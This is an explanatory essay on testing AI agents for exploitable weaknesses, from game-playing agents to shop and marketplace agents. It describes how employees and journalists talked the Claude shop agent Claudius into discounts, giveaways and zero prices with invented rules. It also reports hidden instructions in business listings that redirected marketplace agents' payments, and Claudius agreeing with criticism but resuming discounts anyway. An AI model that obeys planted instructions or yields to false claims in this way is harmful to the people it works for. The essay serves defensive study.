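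Paying testers for each win can discourage them from exploring. Suppose a tester has 30 games left and wins 20% of them with ordinary play, for an expected six wins. A new idea would take ten games to try, all of them losses, and has a one in ten chance of raising the win rate to 80% afterwards. Trying it leads to an average of only 5.2 wins:

0.1 × (20 × 0.8) + 0.9 × (20 × 0.2) = 5.2

The tester would earn more by ignoring the idea, even though the organisers want someone to try it. But with 60 games left, trying it would be worth 13 wins and ordinary play 12, so a longer test encourages exploration. A simpler remedy is to pay testers by the hour and add a large bonus for a plan that keeps winning in later games.

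The organisers should also include at least one outside team, because testers who work for the developer have less reason to embarrass it.

### Practice, replays and communication

Nobody knows in advance how many hours a search will need. DeepMind's testers needed six hours on one map. People in the Arena played with OpenAI Five for an average of two and a half hours, including games as its teammate, though one person played for nearly 30. The organisers should fix the number of hours beforehand or set a rule for stopping, such as ten hours in which no team improves. Otherwise, they may stop just after the agent has had a series of good results.

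Replays make those hours more productive because testers don't have to notice everything while they are trying to win. A tester who suspects the agent has a habit can look for it in 50 recorded games instead of playing 50 more. Replays can also show parts of the map that were hidden during play, which helps testers work out what the agent was reacting to.

Communication between teams also speeds up the search, as when teams traded ideas during the Arena. However, if ten teams win with a plan they all read on the same forum, their wins reflect only one discovery. Teams could search separately for the first half of a test and share their findings in the second. The first half would show how many teams can find a weakness alone, and the second would show how well people can exploit it after sharing what they know.

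### Speed and vision

An agent can win with a poor strategy because it reacts quickly, or lose because it reacts slowly, even if the human players have found no weakness in its strategy. OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, according to Berner and colleagues, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250. The difference is likely to be larger when something unexpected happens, because people probably react more slowly then, while OpenAI Five's delay didn't depend on the state of the game.

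OpenAI Five also received about 16,000 values directly from the game at once at each step, while people had to click to see different parts of the map. Berner and colleagues doubt that this significantly biased the comparison. This access could still hide a weakness, because a standard way to beat people is to attack where they aren't looking.

Testers could try the same plan against an agent with human-like limits and against one without them. If the plan works only against the limited agent, the other agent's speed or vision was probably making up for a weakness in its strategy.

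### What 16 games can show

The results Jaderberg and colleagues report for DeepMind's testers on changing maps could come from as few as 16 games, with four wins and one draw. This is inferred from how the figures were rounded, and 32 or 64 games would fit equally well.

If there were 16 games, the exact 95% interval for the testers' true win rate runs from about 7% to 52%. At a true rate of 7%, they would have had only about a 2.5% chance of winning four or more games. At 52%, they would have had about the same chance of winning four or fewer. (The range of 10% to 50% given earlier comes from a common approximation.)

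| Games | Wins | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 7% to 52% |
| 32 | 8 | 11% to 43% |
| 64 | 16 | 15% to 37% |

With 16 games, the testers could have been roughly as good as the agents and had bad luck, but with 64 that is very unlikely. Measuring a win rate of 25% to within five percentage points would take about 290 games, or 24 hours of play.

To show that a policy is exploitable in a symmetric game, testers have to score more than 50%, counting a draw as half a win. The testers scored about 28% on changing maps, so their result doesn't show that the policy is exploitable there. In a test of 20 games without draws, a team would need at least 15 wins for the 95% interval to lie entirely above 50%.

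### Abandoned games

People abandoned 3,140 of their 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, some right after the teams had chosen their heroes. OpenAI counted all of these as wins for the bots, because people often quit when they are losing. By that count, people won 42 games, or 0.6%. Excluding the abandoned games, they won 42 of 4,117, or 1.0%.

GamesBeat's report combines two ways of counting abandoned games. It gives OpenAI Five 4,075 wins, which excludes those games, and a win rate of 99.4%, which includes them. The win rate without them is 99.0%.

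Neither method shows whether one team could win repeatedly, since the best team's ten straight wins make up only 0.14% of all the games.

The method of counting abandoned games matters much more for a single team. Suppose a trick works in one game out of three, and the team can tell within two minutes whether it has worked. If the team quits whenever the trick fails, it might play 30 games, abandon 20 and win ten. Leaving out the abandoned games gives the team a perfect record, while counting them as losses gives the correct rate of one in three.

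Organisers should normally count an abandoned game as a loss for the team that left, but replay it if the cause was a technical fault. They should decide this before the test and report the number of abandoned games separately. Quitting early may be a good use of a team's time, since the team can start its next attempt sooner.

### Why one team's games aren't independent

The usual formula for a confidence interval treats games as independent, with the same chance of a win in each. For 42 wins in 7,257 games, it gives a range of 0.4% to 0.8%. That range is too narrow, because the same five people bring the same skills and often the same plan to each of their games, and they learn from one game to the next. The ten-win team accounts for almost a quarter of the human wins.

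Some of the winning teams presumably shared players, since the 29 teams had 145 places in total but GamesBeat counts only 115 winning players.

Statisticians can correct for such clusters by estimating how many independent games would carry as much information:

effective number of games = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of games, *m* is the number each team plays, and *ρ* measures how alike one team's results are. *ρ* is 0 if a team's results are no more alike than results from different teams, and 1 if each team always wins or always loses. If ten teams play 20 games each and *ρ* is 0.2, their 200 games give as much information as about 42 independent games. If *ρ* is 1, they give as much as ten, one for each team.

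The correction can't be calculated from a single team, because there is no other team to compare it with. The interval for DeepMind's two testers therefore applies only to those two people at that stage of their practice. Other professional testers could have done much better or worse.

Another problem is that choosing teams by their results inflates their win rate. GamesBeat gives a win rate of 24% for teams that won at least once. Suppose every team played six games and had the same 5% chance of winning each one. About 26% of the teams would win at least once, and those teams would average a 19% win rate despite being no better than the rest. The 24% figure is therefore little evidence of how well the winning teams would do in their next games.

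### Learning curves and confirmation games

A learning curve shows how a team's win rate changes as it practises. Here are invented results for two teams that each play 60 games:

| | Games 1–20 | Games 21–40 | Games 41–60 | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 5 wins | 5 wins | 5 wins | 25% |
| Team B | 0 wins | 1 win | 14 wins | 25% |

The pooled averages are identical, but only Team B seems to have found a way to beat the agent. Team B's 70% win rate in the last 20 games is a better guide to its next game than its overall average. The curve also shows roughly how much practice Team B needed to find the weakness.

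Fourteen wins in 20 games could be luck, since the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 46% to 88%. Luck is a bigger problem when organisers pick the best of many teams, because the team with the best late results was probably also luckier than average.

The solution is for a team that thinks it has found a weakness to stop searching, write down its plan and play, say, 20 new games against the same frozen policy. Only these games count towards its win rate. If it wins 16, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%, which is good evidence that the plan works for this team. Giving the written plan to a second team would show whether other people can use it.

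If several teams enter this stage, one may still do well by chance. The organisers can ask the best team to play another 20 games, or require a higher win rate when more teams take part. They should also use the same kind of maps as in the search, and test the effect of changing maps separately, with a factorial design like the one described earlier.

### When nobody wins

If people win none of *n* independent games against an agent, their true chance of winning a game is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). If people win each game with probability *p*, the chance that they win none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 games without a human win, the upper limit is about 1%.

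The rule is imprecise for short tests. Angliss and colleagues' Pokémon agent won all five of its games against an intermediate player. The rule gives an upper limit of 60% on that player's true win rate, while the exact calculation gives 45%.

A more serious problem is that games aren't independent when the opponent is searching for a weakness. Someone trying every combination of a three-digit lock in order could fail 999 times. The rule would then put the chance of success on the next try below 0.3%, but the next try is certain to open the lock, and so is every later try with the same combination.

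The Arena shows the same problem in a real test. The first human win came after 459 games, when the rule gave a limit of about 0.65% on the human win rate. The final rate for the whole event was 0.58%, so the limit was sensible for the average, but one team went on to win ten games in a row.

The rule works better when *n* counts separate teams, each with its full hours of practice. If ten such teams all fail to find a weakness, the exact limit on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 26%. If only one team tries and fails, the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Getting the limit below 5% would take about 59 teams, all of them failing.

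Even then, a weakness that only one team in 50 can find may matter a great deal if that team publishes its plan.

### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, the next large model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. The game resembles Dota 2, with two teams of five trying to destroy each other's base. T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, accepted, and a co-founder of the game's publisher offered to discuss the match.

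GameRevolution quotes two conditions that Musk set for Grok 5. It must watch the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with normal eyesight, and it must react and click "no faster than human". These limits address a common objection to earlier matches. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) recalls that after OpenAI Five beat OG, the team's captain, N0tail, complained that the machine could repeatedly "out-reflex" him.

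The speed limit still needs a number. Sheep Esports takes it to mean average human ability, but Musk's wording would also allow Grok 5 to match the fastest human. The difference could matter against professionals, who are probably faster than average.

Musk's two conditions don't cover whether people may practise against Grok 5 before the match, how many games the teams would play, or whether Grok 5 could change between games. According to Sheep Esports, Musk wants Grok 5 to learn the game by reading and experimenting, so it might well keep learning during the match. It could presumably also read about T1's past games, while T1 might have no Grok 5 games to study.

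If T1 doesn't practise against Grok 5 first, the match would test how strong Grok 5 is against a team new to it. If Grok 5 won 3–0, T1's true chance of winning each game could still be as high as 63%, even if the games were independent. We would learn even less about how T1 would do after a month of preparation. To find out, xAI could give T1 a frozen copy of Grok 5 and its replays several weeks before the match and, for comparison, have another strong team play without preparation.

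The match between Grok 5 and T1 has almost certainly not taken place. After T1 replied to Elon Musk's offer, *LoL World Champs T1 Take Up Elon Musk Offer of Match* (esports.net) reported that nothing was final. xAI had not released Grok 5 by 7 December 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. T1 is also no longer the obvious opponent, since Gen.G and BLG reached the 2026 world final (정, *젠지와 BLG, 15일 오전 4시 월즈 결승 격돌…이기는 팀이 창단 첫 우승*, 2026).

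### What a report should state

A report of a human probe should include:

- the version of the agent, and whether its weights or notes changed between games
- the maps and rules, including which maps the agent had trained on and how often each one repeated
- the number of teams, their skill, their pay and any ties to the developer
- the hours of practice, the rule for stopping, and what testers could learn from replays or from one another
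- the agent's reaction times, click rate and view of the game, alongside those of the testers
- every team's wins, draws, losses and abandoned games, in the order it played them
- the results of the confirmation games, with an interval
- the plan that worked, or the main plans that failed

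## How far do the results carry to open settings?

Even a well-run test shows only how a policy performs under that test's rules. Outside games, agents often work in open settings such as shops, marketplaces and roads. They meet people they know nothing about and face situations that nobody can list in advance, and anyone who finds a weakness can exploit it for real gains, such as money or time.

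OpenAI Five's Arena was open in that anyone could register, but every opponent had to play by the rules of Dota 2, and a win brought little beyond prestige.

### What Brockman, Ross and Tseng infer from games

Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that the Arena made OpenAI more confident that the systems it later deployed "will be able to be made robust and hard to subvert".

The OpenAI Five Arena offers some support for the idea that the results carry to open settings, since more than 39,000 people took part and only one team had a long winning streak. But the rules also protected the bots by limiting matches to the 18 heroes, out of the game's 115, that OpenAI Five could play. An open setting such as a shop can't be limited in this way, because customers can always ask for something new.

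Philip Ross's remark in IEEE Spectrum about Lee at Gettysburg suggests a different reason for confidence, which is that opponents can't practise for a situation that never repeats. The argument works well for a general but less well for software, because thousands of copies of one policy can run at the same time.

Tseng and colleagues are the most pessimistic. They argue that superhuman average play doesn't make a system robust, and that open-ended applications will probably be harder to protect than Go. They expected Go to be an easy case for several reasons:

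- Go programs play far better than any person, while in 2024 image classifiers and language models often struggled to match people.
- An opponent can choose only from a limited set of legal moves.
- One side's gain is the other's loss, so a program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary performance to become robust.
- The ring attack gave developers a clear target, and people can easily teach novices to defend against it.

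The third reason matters most outside games, because removing an exploitable habit in an open setting can make the agent worse at its job. A Go program loses nothing, in principle, by learning to defend its rings, but a shopkeeper that distrusts everyone will turn away honest customers, and a car that never gives way will cause crashes.

On the other hand, the Go programs faced adversaries that could practise at length against a copy, which is a harsher attack than most deployed agents will face. Tseng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of robustness. An agent is "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid. It has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computing power. It has high inference-compute robustness if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by thinking for longer.

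An operator can make it much harder to train an adversary by hiding the network and limiting the number of games, but these measures do little to protect against a blunder that people can learn to provoke. The Go results show that a superhuman agent isn't necessarily robust, but they don't show how often people will find weaknesses in agents built for other tasks.

### Many copies of one policy

A calculation with invented numbers shows why copying matters. If one customer in 10,000 happens to find a way to get free goods from a shop agent, a single shop with 50 customers a day would run for 200 days on average before someone found it. A chain of 1,000 such shops has 50,000 customers a day, so the chance that someone finds it on the first day is over 99%.

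All the shops use the same policy, so a trick that depends on the agent's general habits will work in every one of them, even though the encounter may look new to each customer, with different goods in a different town. A trick that depends on one shop's stock won't work in the others, and Ross's argument holds for this kind of weakness, provided that people can't study that shop for long.

Agents can share a weakness without being identical, as the ring attack's success against several Go programs showed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, raises the same concern about businesses run by AI agents, since agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons.

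### What an operator can change

Most of the game tests used frozen policies. But an operator can update a deployed agent, limit how often each person uses it, and switch it off when losses mount. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending Go programs in a similar way, by continually changing the program while adversaries are still learning to exploit it.

Speed matters because the total loss from a known trick is roughly:

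loss = uses per day × loss per use × days until the repair

If 200 people a day use a trick that costs the shop $15 each time, fixing it after three days limits the loss to $9,000. An operator that responds quickly could make each trick short-lived but, like KataGo's developers, should expect to make repeated fixes.

Agents built on language models can also adapt within a conversation without any change to their weights. For example, a shop agent that has just given a customer two refunds can refuse a third. However, this flexibility also gives customers a new way to exploit the agent, which is to tell it that the shop's rules have changed. Players could not exploit OpenAI Five this way because they had no means of telling it that the rules of Dota 2 had changed.

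Outside games, people can get the better of an agent in two ways. They can exploit a learned regularity by noticing how the agent tends to respond and then setting up the same situation again, as the Capture the Flag testers did. Or they can persuade the agent with a false story or instruction, which requires no study of its habits. These methods can overlap, because people can also learn that a certain story always works. But an agent can resist one much better than the other, so it matters which one a study tested.

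### A shopkeeper that liked to say yes

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get it to misbehave.

Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, but it was much less careful with money. Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

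Claudius tended to give in when customers pressed for a better price, and they kept pressing, which comes close to exploiting a learned regularity. Its return to discounts also shows that an agent can agree with a criticism in conversation without changing its later behaviour. But Anthropic doesn't report how many requests failed, so we can't calculate a success rate as we could for a game.

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had newer models, better tools and a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared over the second phase.

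The fall in discounts overstates the improvement. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of an item. Employees were also tiring of asking for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if Claudius had stayed the same.

One employee later convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had become the actual CEO. The false vote shows that a plausible claim was enough to persuade the system. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

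Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, so they behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. The most useful changes included making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The manager helped less, probably because it used the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that the shop lost more than $1,000 during the three-week test. According to the Journal's account, quoted by NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had persuaded it to buy for marketing. In another episode, quoted by FlowingData, a journalist invented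 a company rule and told Claudius that it had to stop charging, and all the prices dropped to zero.

These are again mainly cases of persuasion. The journalists had weeks to practise, but they did not need to know how Claudius had behaved before in order to invent a rule. Anthropic had added no special defences against such tricks in either phase. The losses therefore show how an ordinary language model behaves in a shop, but are weak evidence of how well a protected one would do.

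A shop open to the public is a better example of an open setting because its customers are strangers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greet customers. The article reports no exploitation of the agent, but a journalist's visit isn't a search for weaknesses.

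### Agents that buy and bargain

*Magentic Marketplace* was built for a different kind of test, in which agents deal mostly with one another.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market. Some agents act for customers who want a meal or a building contractor, and others act for the businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The customers' agents strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Even in the case with the weakest preference, the agent chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, so a business that moved from third place to first would make about 4.5 times as many sales.

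Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but businesses may learn to reply quickly with a worse one. Suppose a meal is worth $40 to a customer, the fastest restaurant charges $24 and a slower one charges $16. If the agent accepts the first offer, the customer gains $16 instead of $24. A business could exploit this habit on any order, but none in the study did. The agents didn't learn from earlier sales, so no business could discover the advantage of replying quickly.

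The researchers tested persuasion separately by adding fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to a business's description. Some models were easy to manipulate, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. A test of persuasion alone would therefore have made it look much safer than it was.

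Project Vend also used Sonnet 4.5 in part of its second phase. Anthropic doesn't say which tricks worked on which model, so the two results may not conflict. Resisting a false claim in a restaurant's description is a narrower task than resisting colleagues who can keep talking and change their story. Both projects used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better at either task.

Studies of bargaining have found other regularities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents could work out what the other side wanted but often failed to use this to their advantage. The opening offers largely determined the final deals. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), every language-model buyer limited to exchanging numbers opened at $225,000, while people opened near the middle of the range acceptable to both sides. When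 selling, two of the models revealed their lowest acceptable price early.

A person who knew these habits could probably get a better deal by making an extreme opening offer or by waiting for the seller to reveal its limit. Neither result shows that anyone learned to do this. Bluffing can also work. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites earlier evidence of persuasion, a finding that tactics such as pretending to be desperate can raise a negotiator's payoff by 20%.

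As a remedy, the freight paper proposes that a fixed program calculate every price and the language model only write the messages. A customer then can't use a sad story to persuade the system to change the price. But the fixed program is a frozen policy, so a customer who negotiates often might learn when it makes concessions and exploit the pattern.

### Losses that nobody notices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives operators a reason to doubt that customers will complain when an agent serves them badly. In December 2025, agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version of the market that counted.

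In two parallel versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. But people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 employees who had a different model in each of these versions, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one.

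The experiment shows that people can lose money through a weaker agent without noticing, so if somebody found a way to gain $2 from every deal, the agent's owner might never report a problem. Nobody was trying to exploit the agents, however, so the experiment isn't evidence of a learned regularity or a persuadable system.

### Would people exploit a cooperative machine?

A weakness does harm only if people are willing to exploit it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from an earlier experiment in the United States. Some played a trust game for real money. The first player could stop, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second. The second player could then repay that trust, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

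In the United States, 75% of second players repaid another person's trust, but only 34% repaid an AI agent's. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Americans who took advantage of the agent also reported less guilt than Japanese participants who did, averaging 0.7 against 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6.

These rates determine whether trusting earns more than stopping. The first player gets a safe 30 points by stopping. Trusting earns 70 points if the second player reciprocates and nothing otherwise, so it earns more on average only when more than 43% of second players reciprocate. In the United States, people who trusted another person earned an average of 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points, while AI agents that trusted a person earned only 0.34 × 70 = 23.8. An agent that learned to trust people by copying how they treat one another would therefore do worse there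 than if it stopped, although it would do better in Japan.

The participants played only once and knew the rules, so they didn't discover a habit through play. The experiment shows that they were willing to exploit a machine. Game tests can't measure this willingness because players are supposed to try to win.

Automated cars give people a similar choice, since developers mostly program them to drive cautiously. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) showed 36 drivers videos of encounters with automated and human-driven cars. The drivers first watched each kind of car in six scenes, in which the automated car was more likely to act cautiously. In four more scenes, they said what they would do, such as whether they would turn left in front of an oncoming car or wait.

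The 12 drivers with an aggressive style were more likely to push ahead of an automated car than a human-driven one, with odds 2.64 times as high. At those odds, a driver who would push ahead of a human-driven car half the time would do so about 73% of the time with an automated one. Moderate and defensive drivers showed no such difference, and there was no significant effect across all 36 drivers. This is weak evidence that people exploit a regularity they have learned. The aggressive drivers may have acted on what they saw in the first six scenes, but they also knew which cars were automated, and they only stated what they would do.

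Studies disagree about whether pedestrians are bolder with automated vehicles than with human drivers. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* found that people crossed more readily in front of automated vehicles when they expected less risk from them than from human drivers. Some said they crossed "without hesitation" because they relied on the vehicle to be passive. They were using a regularity in the vehicle's behaviour, though they may have expected it from the start. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* surveyed pedestrians and found them more cautious with automated vehicles in every scenario but one. People who think an automated car might fail to stop have little reason to test it.

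People could learn to exploit self-driving cars as they gain experience with them. If every car in a fleet follows the same cautious rule, a pedestrian who learns that one car always stops knows that they all will. Making the cars less willing to stop would remove this weakness but endanger people. Ma and Zhang suggest that cars instead predict how each driver will behave and adjust to it.

### What a passed test would justify

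If ten teams each spend 40 hours searching for a weakness in a shop agent and find none, up to 26% of similar teams might still succeed, as with any ten failed searches. The 400 hours of searching also roughly indicate how long the result stays informative once the agent is in use.

If each copy of the agent talks to customers for eight hours a day, and 1% of that time is with people looking for a weakness, those people will spend 80 hours a day searching across a chain of 1,000 shops and pass the testers' total in five days. In a single shop, they would need more than 13 years. An hour with a professional tester is probably worth more than an hour with a curious customer, but customers can share what they find. A single shop also loses the advantage of its size if it uses the same agent as a large chain, because people can practise at the chain.

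Passing the test would therefore justify starting with a few copies of the agent, for weeks or months, in work where each loss is small and reversible. Selling snacks or buying office supplies below a fixed price would qualify. The operator could add copies gradually if monitoring found no problems. Changing the model, tools or instructions would call for a new test, because the old one covered a different agent.

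Monitoring only the average profit would miss most weaknesses. Suppose that profits vary from deal to deal with a standard deviation of $10, and that a trick costs the operator $2 each time. If 5% of customers use it, the average falls by only 10 cents, and the operator needs about 40,000 deals before that fall is twice its standard error. If the operator could examine only the deals in which customers use the trick, 100 would be enough. The operator should therefore look for customers who repeatedly do unusually well, and for similar requests from different accounts, since one person can open several.

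The monitoring shouldn't rely only on another copy of the same model, which may miss the same things, as Claudius's manager did. It also shouldn't judge an agent by how sensible its messages look. When Cosentino and colleagues made agents state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual moves looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. Simple limits are more dependable because they cap the loss even from a trick that nobody has detected. An example is a rule that the agent can't sell below cost or give more than $50 in refunds a day without a person's approval.

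A passed test would not justify letting an agent agree to large contracts alone, because one successful exploit could cost more than the monitoring could save. People should approve each of those contracts. For automated cars, a test with human players could estimate how much time people can make a car lose by stepping in front of it. Showing that the car is safe would take much more evidence than a few hundred hours without a failure, because even a very rare failure can kill someone.

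The search for weaknesses should also continue after the agent goes into use. Anthropic's employees lost interest after months of testing Claudius, which is partly why the company turned to the journalists. Brockman valued the Arena for its community of people keen to study the bots. An operator can't count on such enthusiasm, but it can pay for reports. A customer who finds a trick worth $15 per use would earn more by reporting it for $500 than by using it a few times, but not if they can automate it and use it in 1,000 shops.
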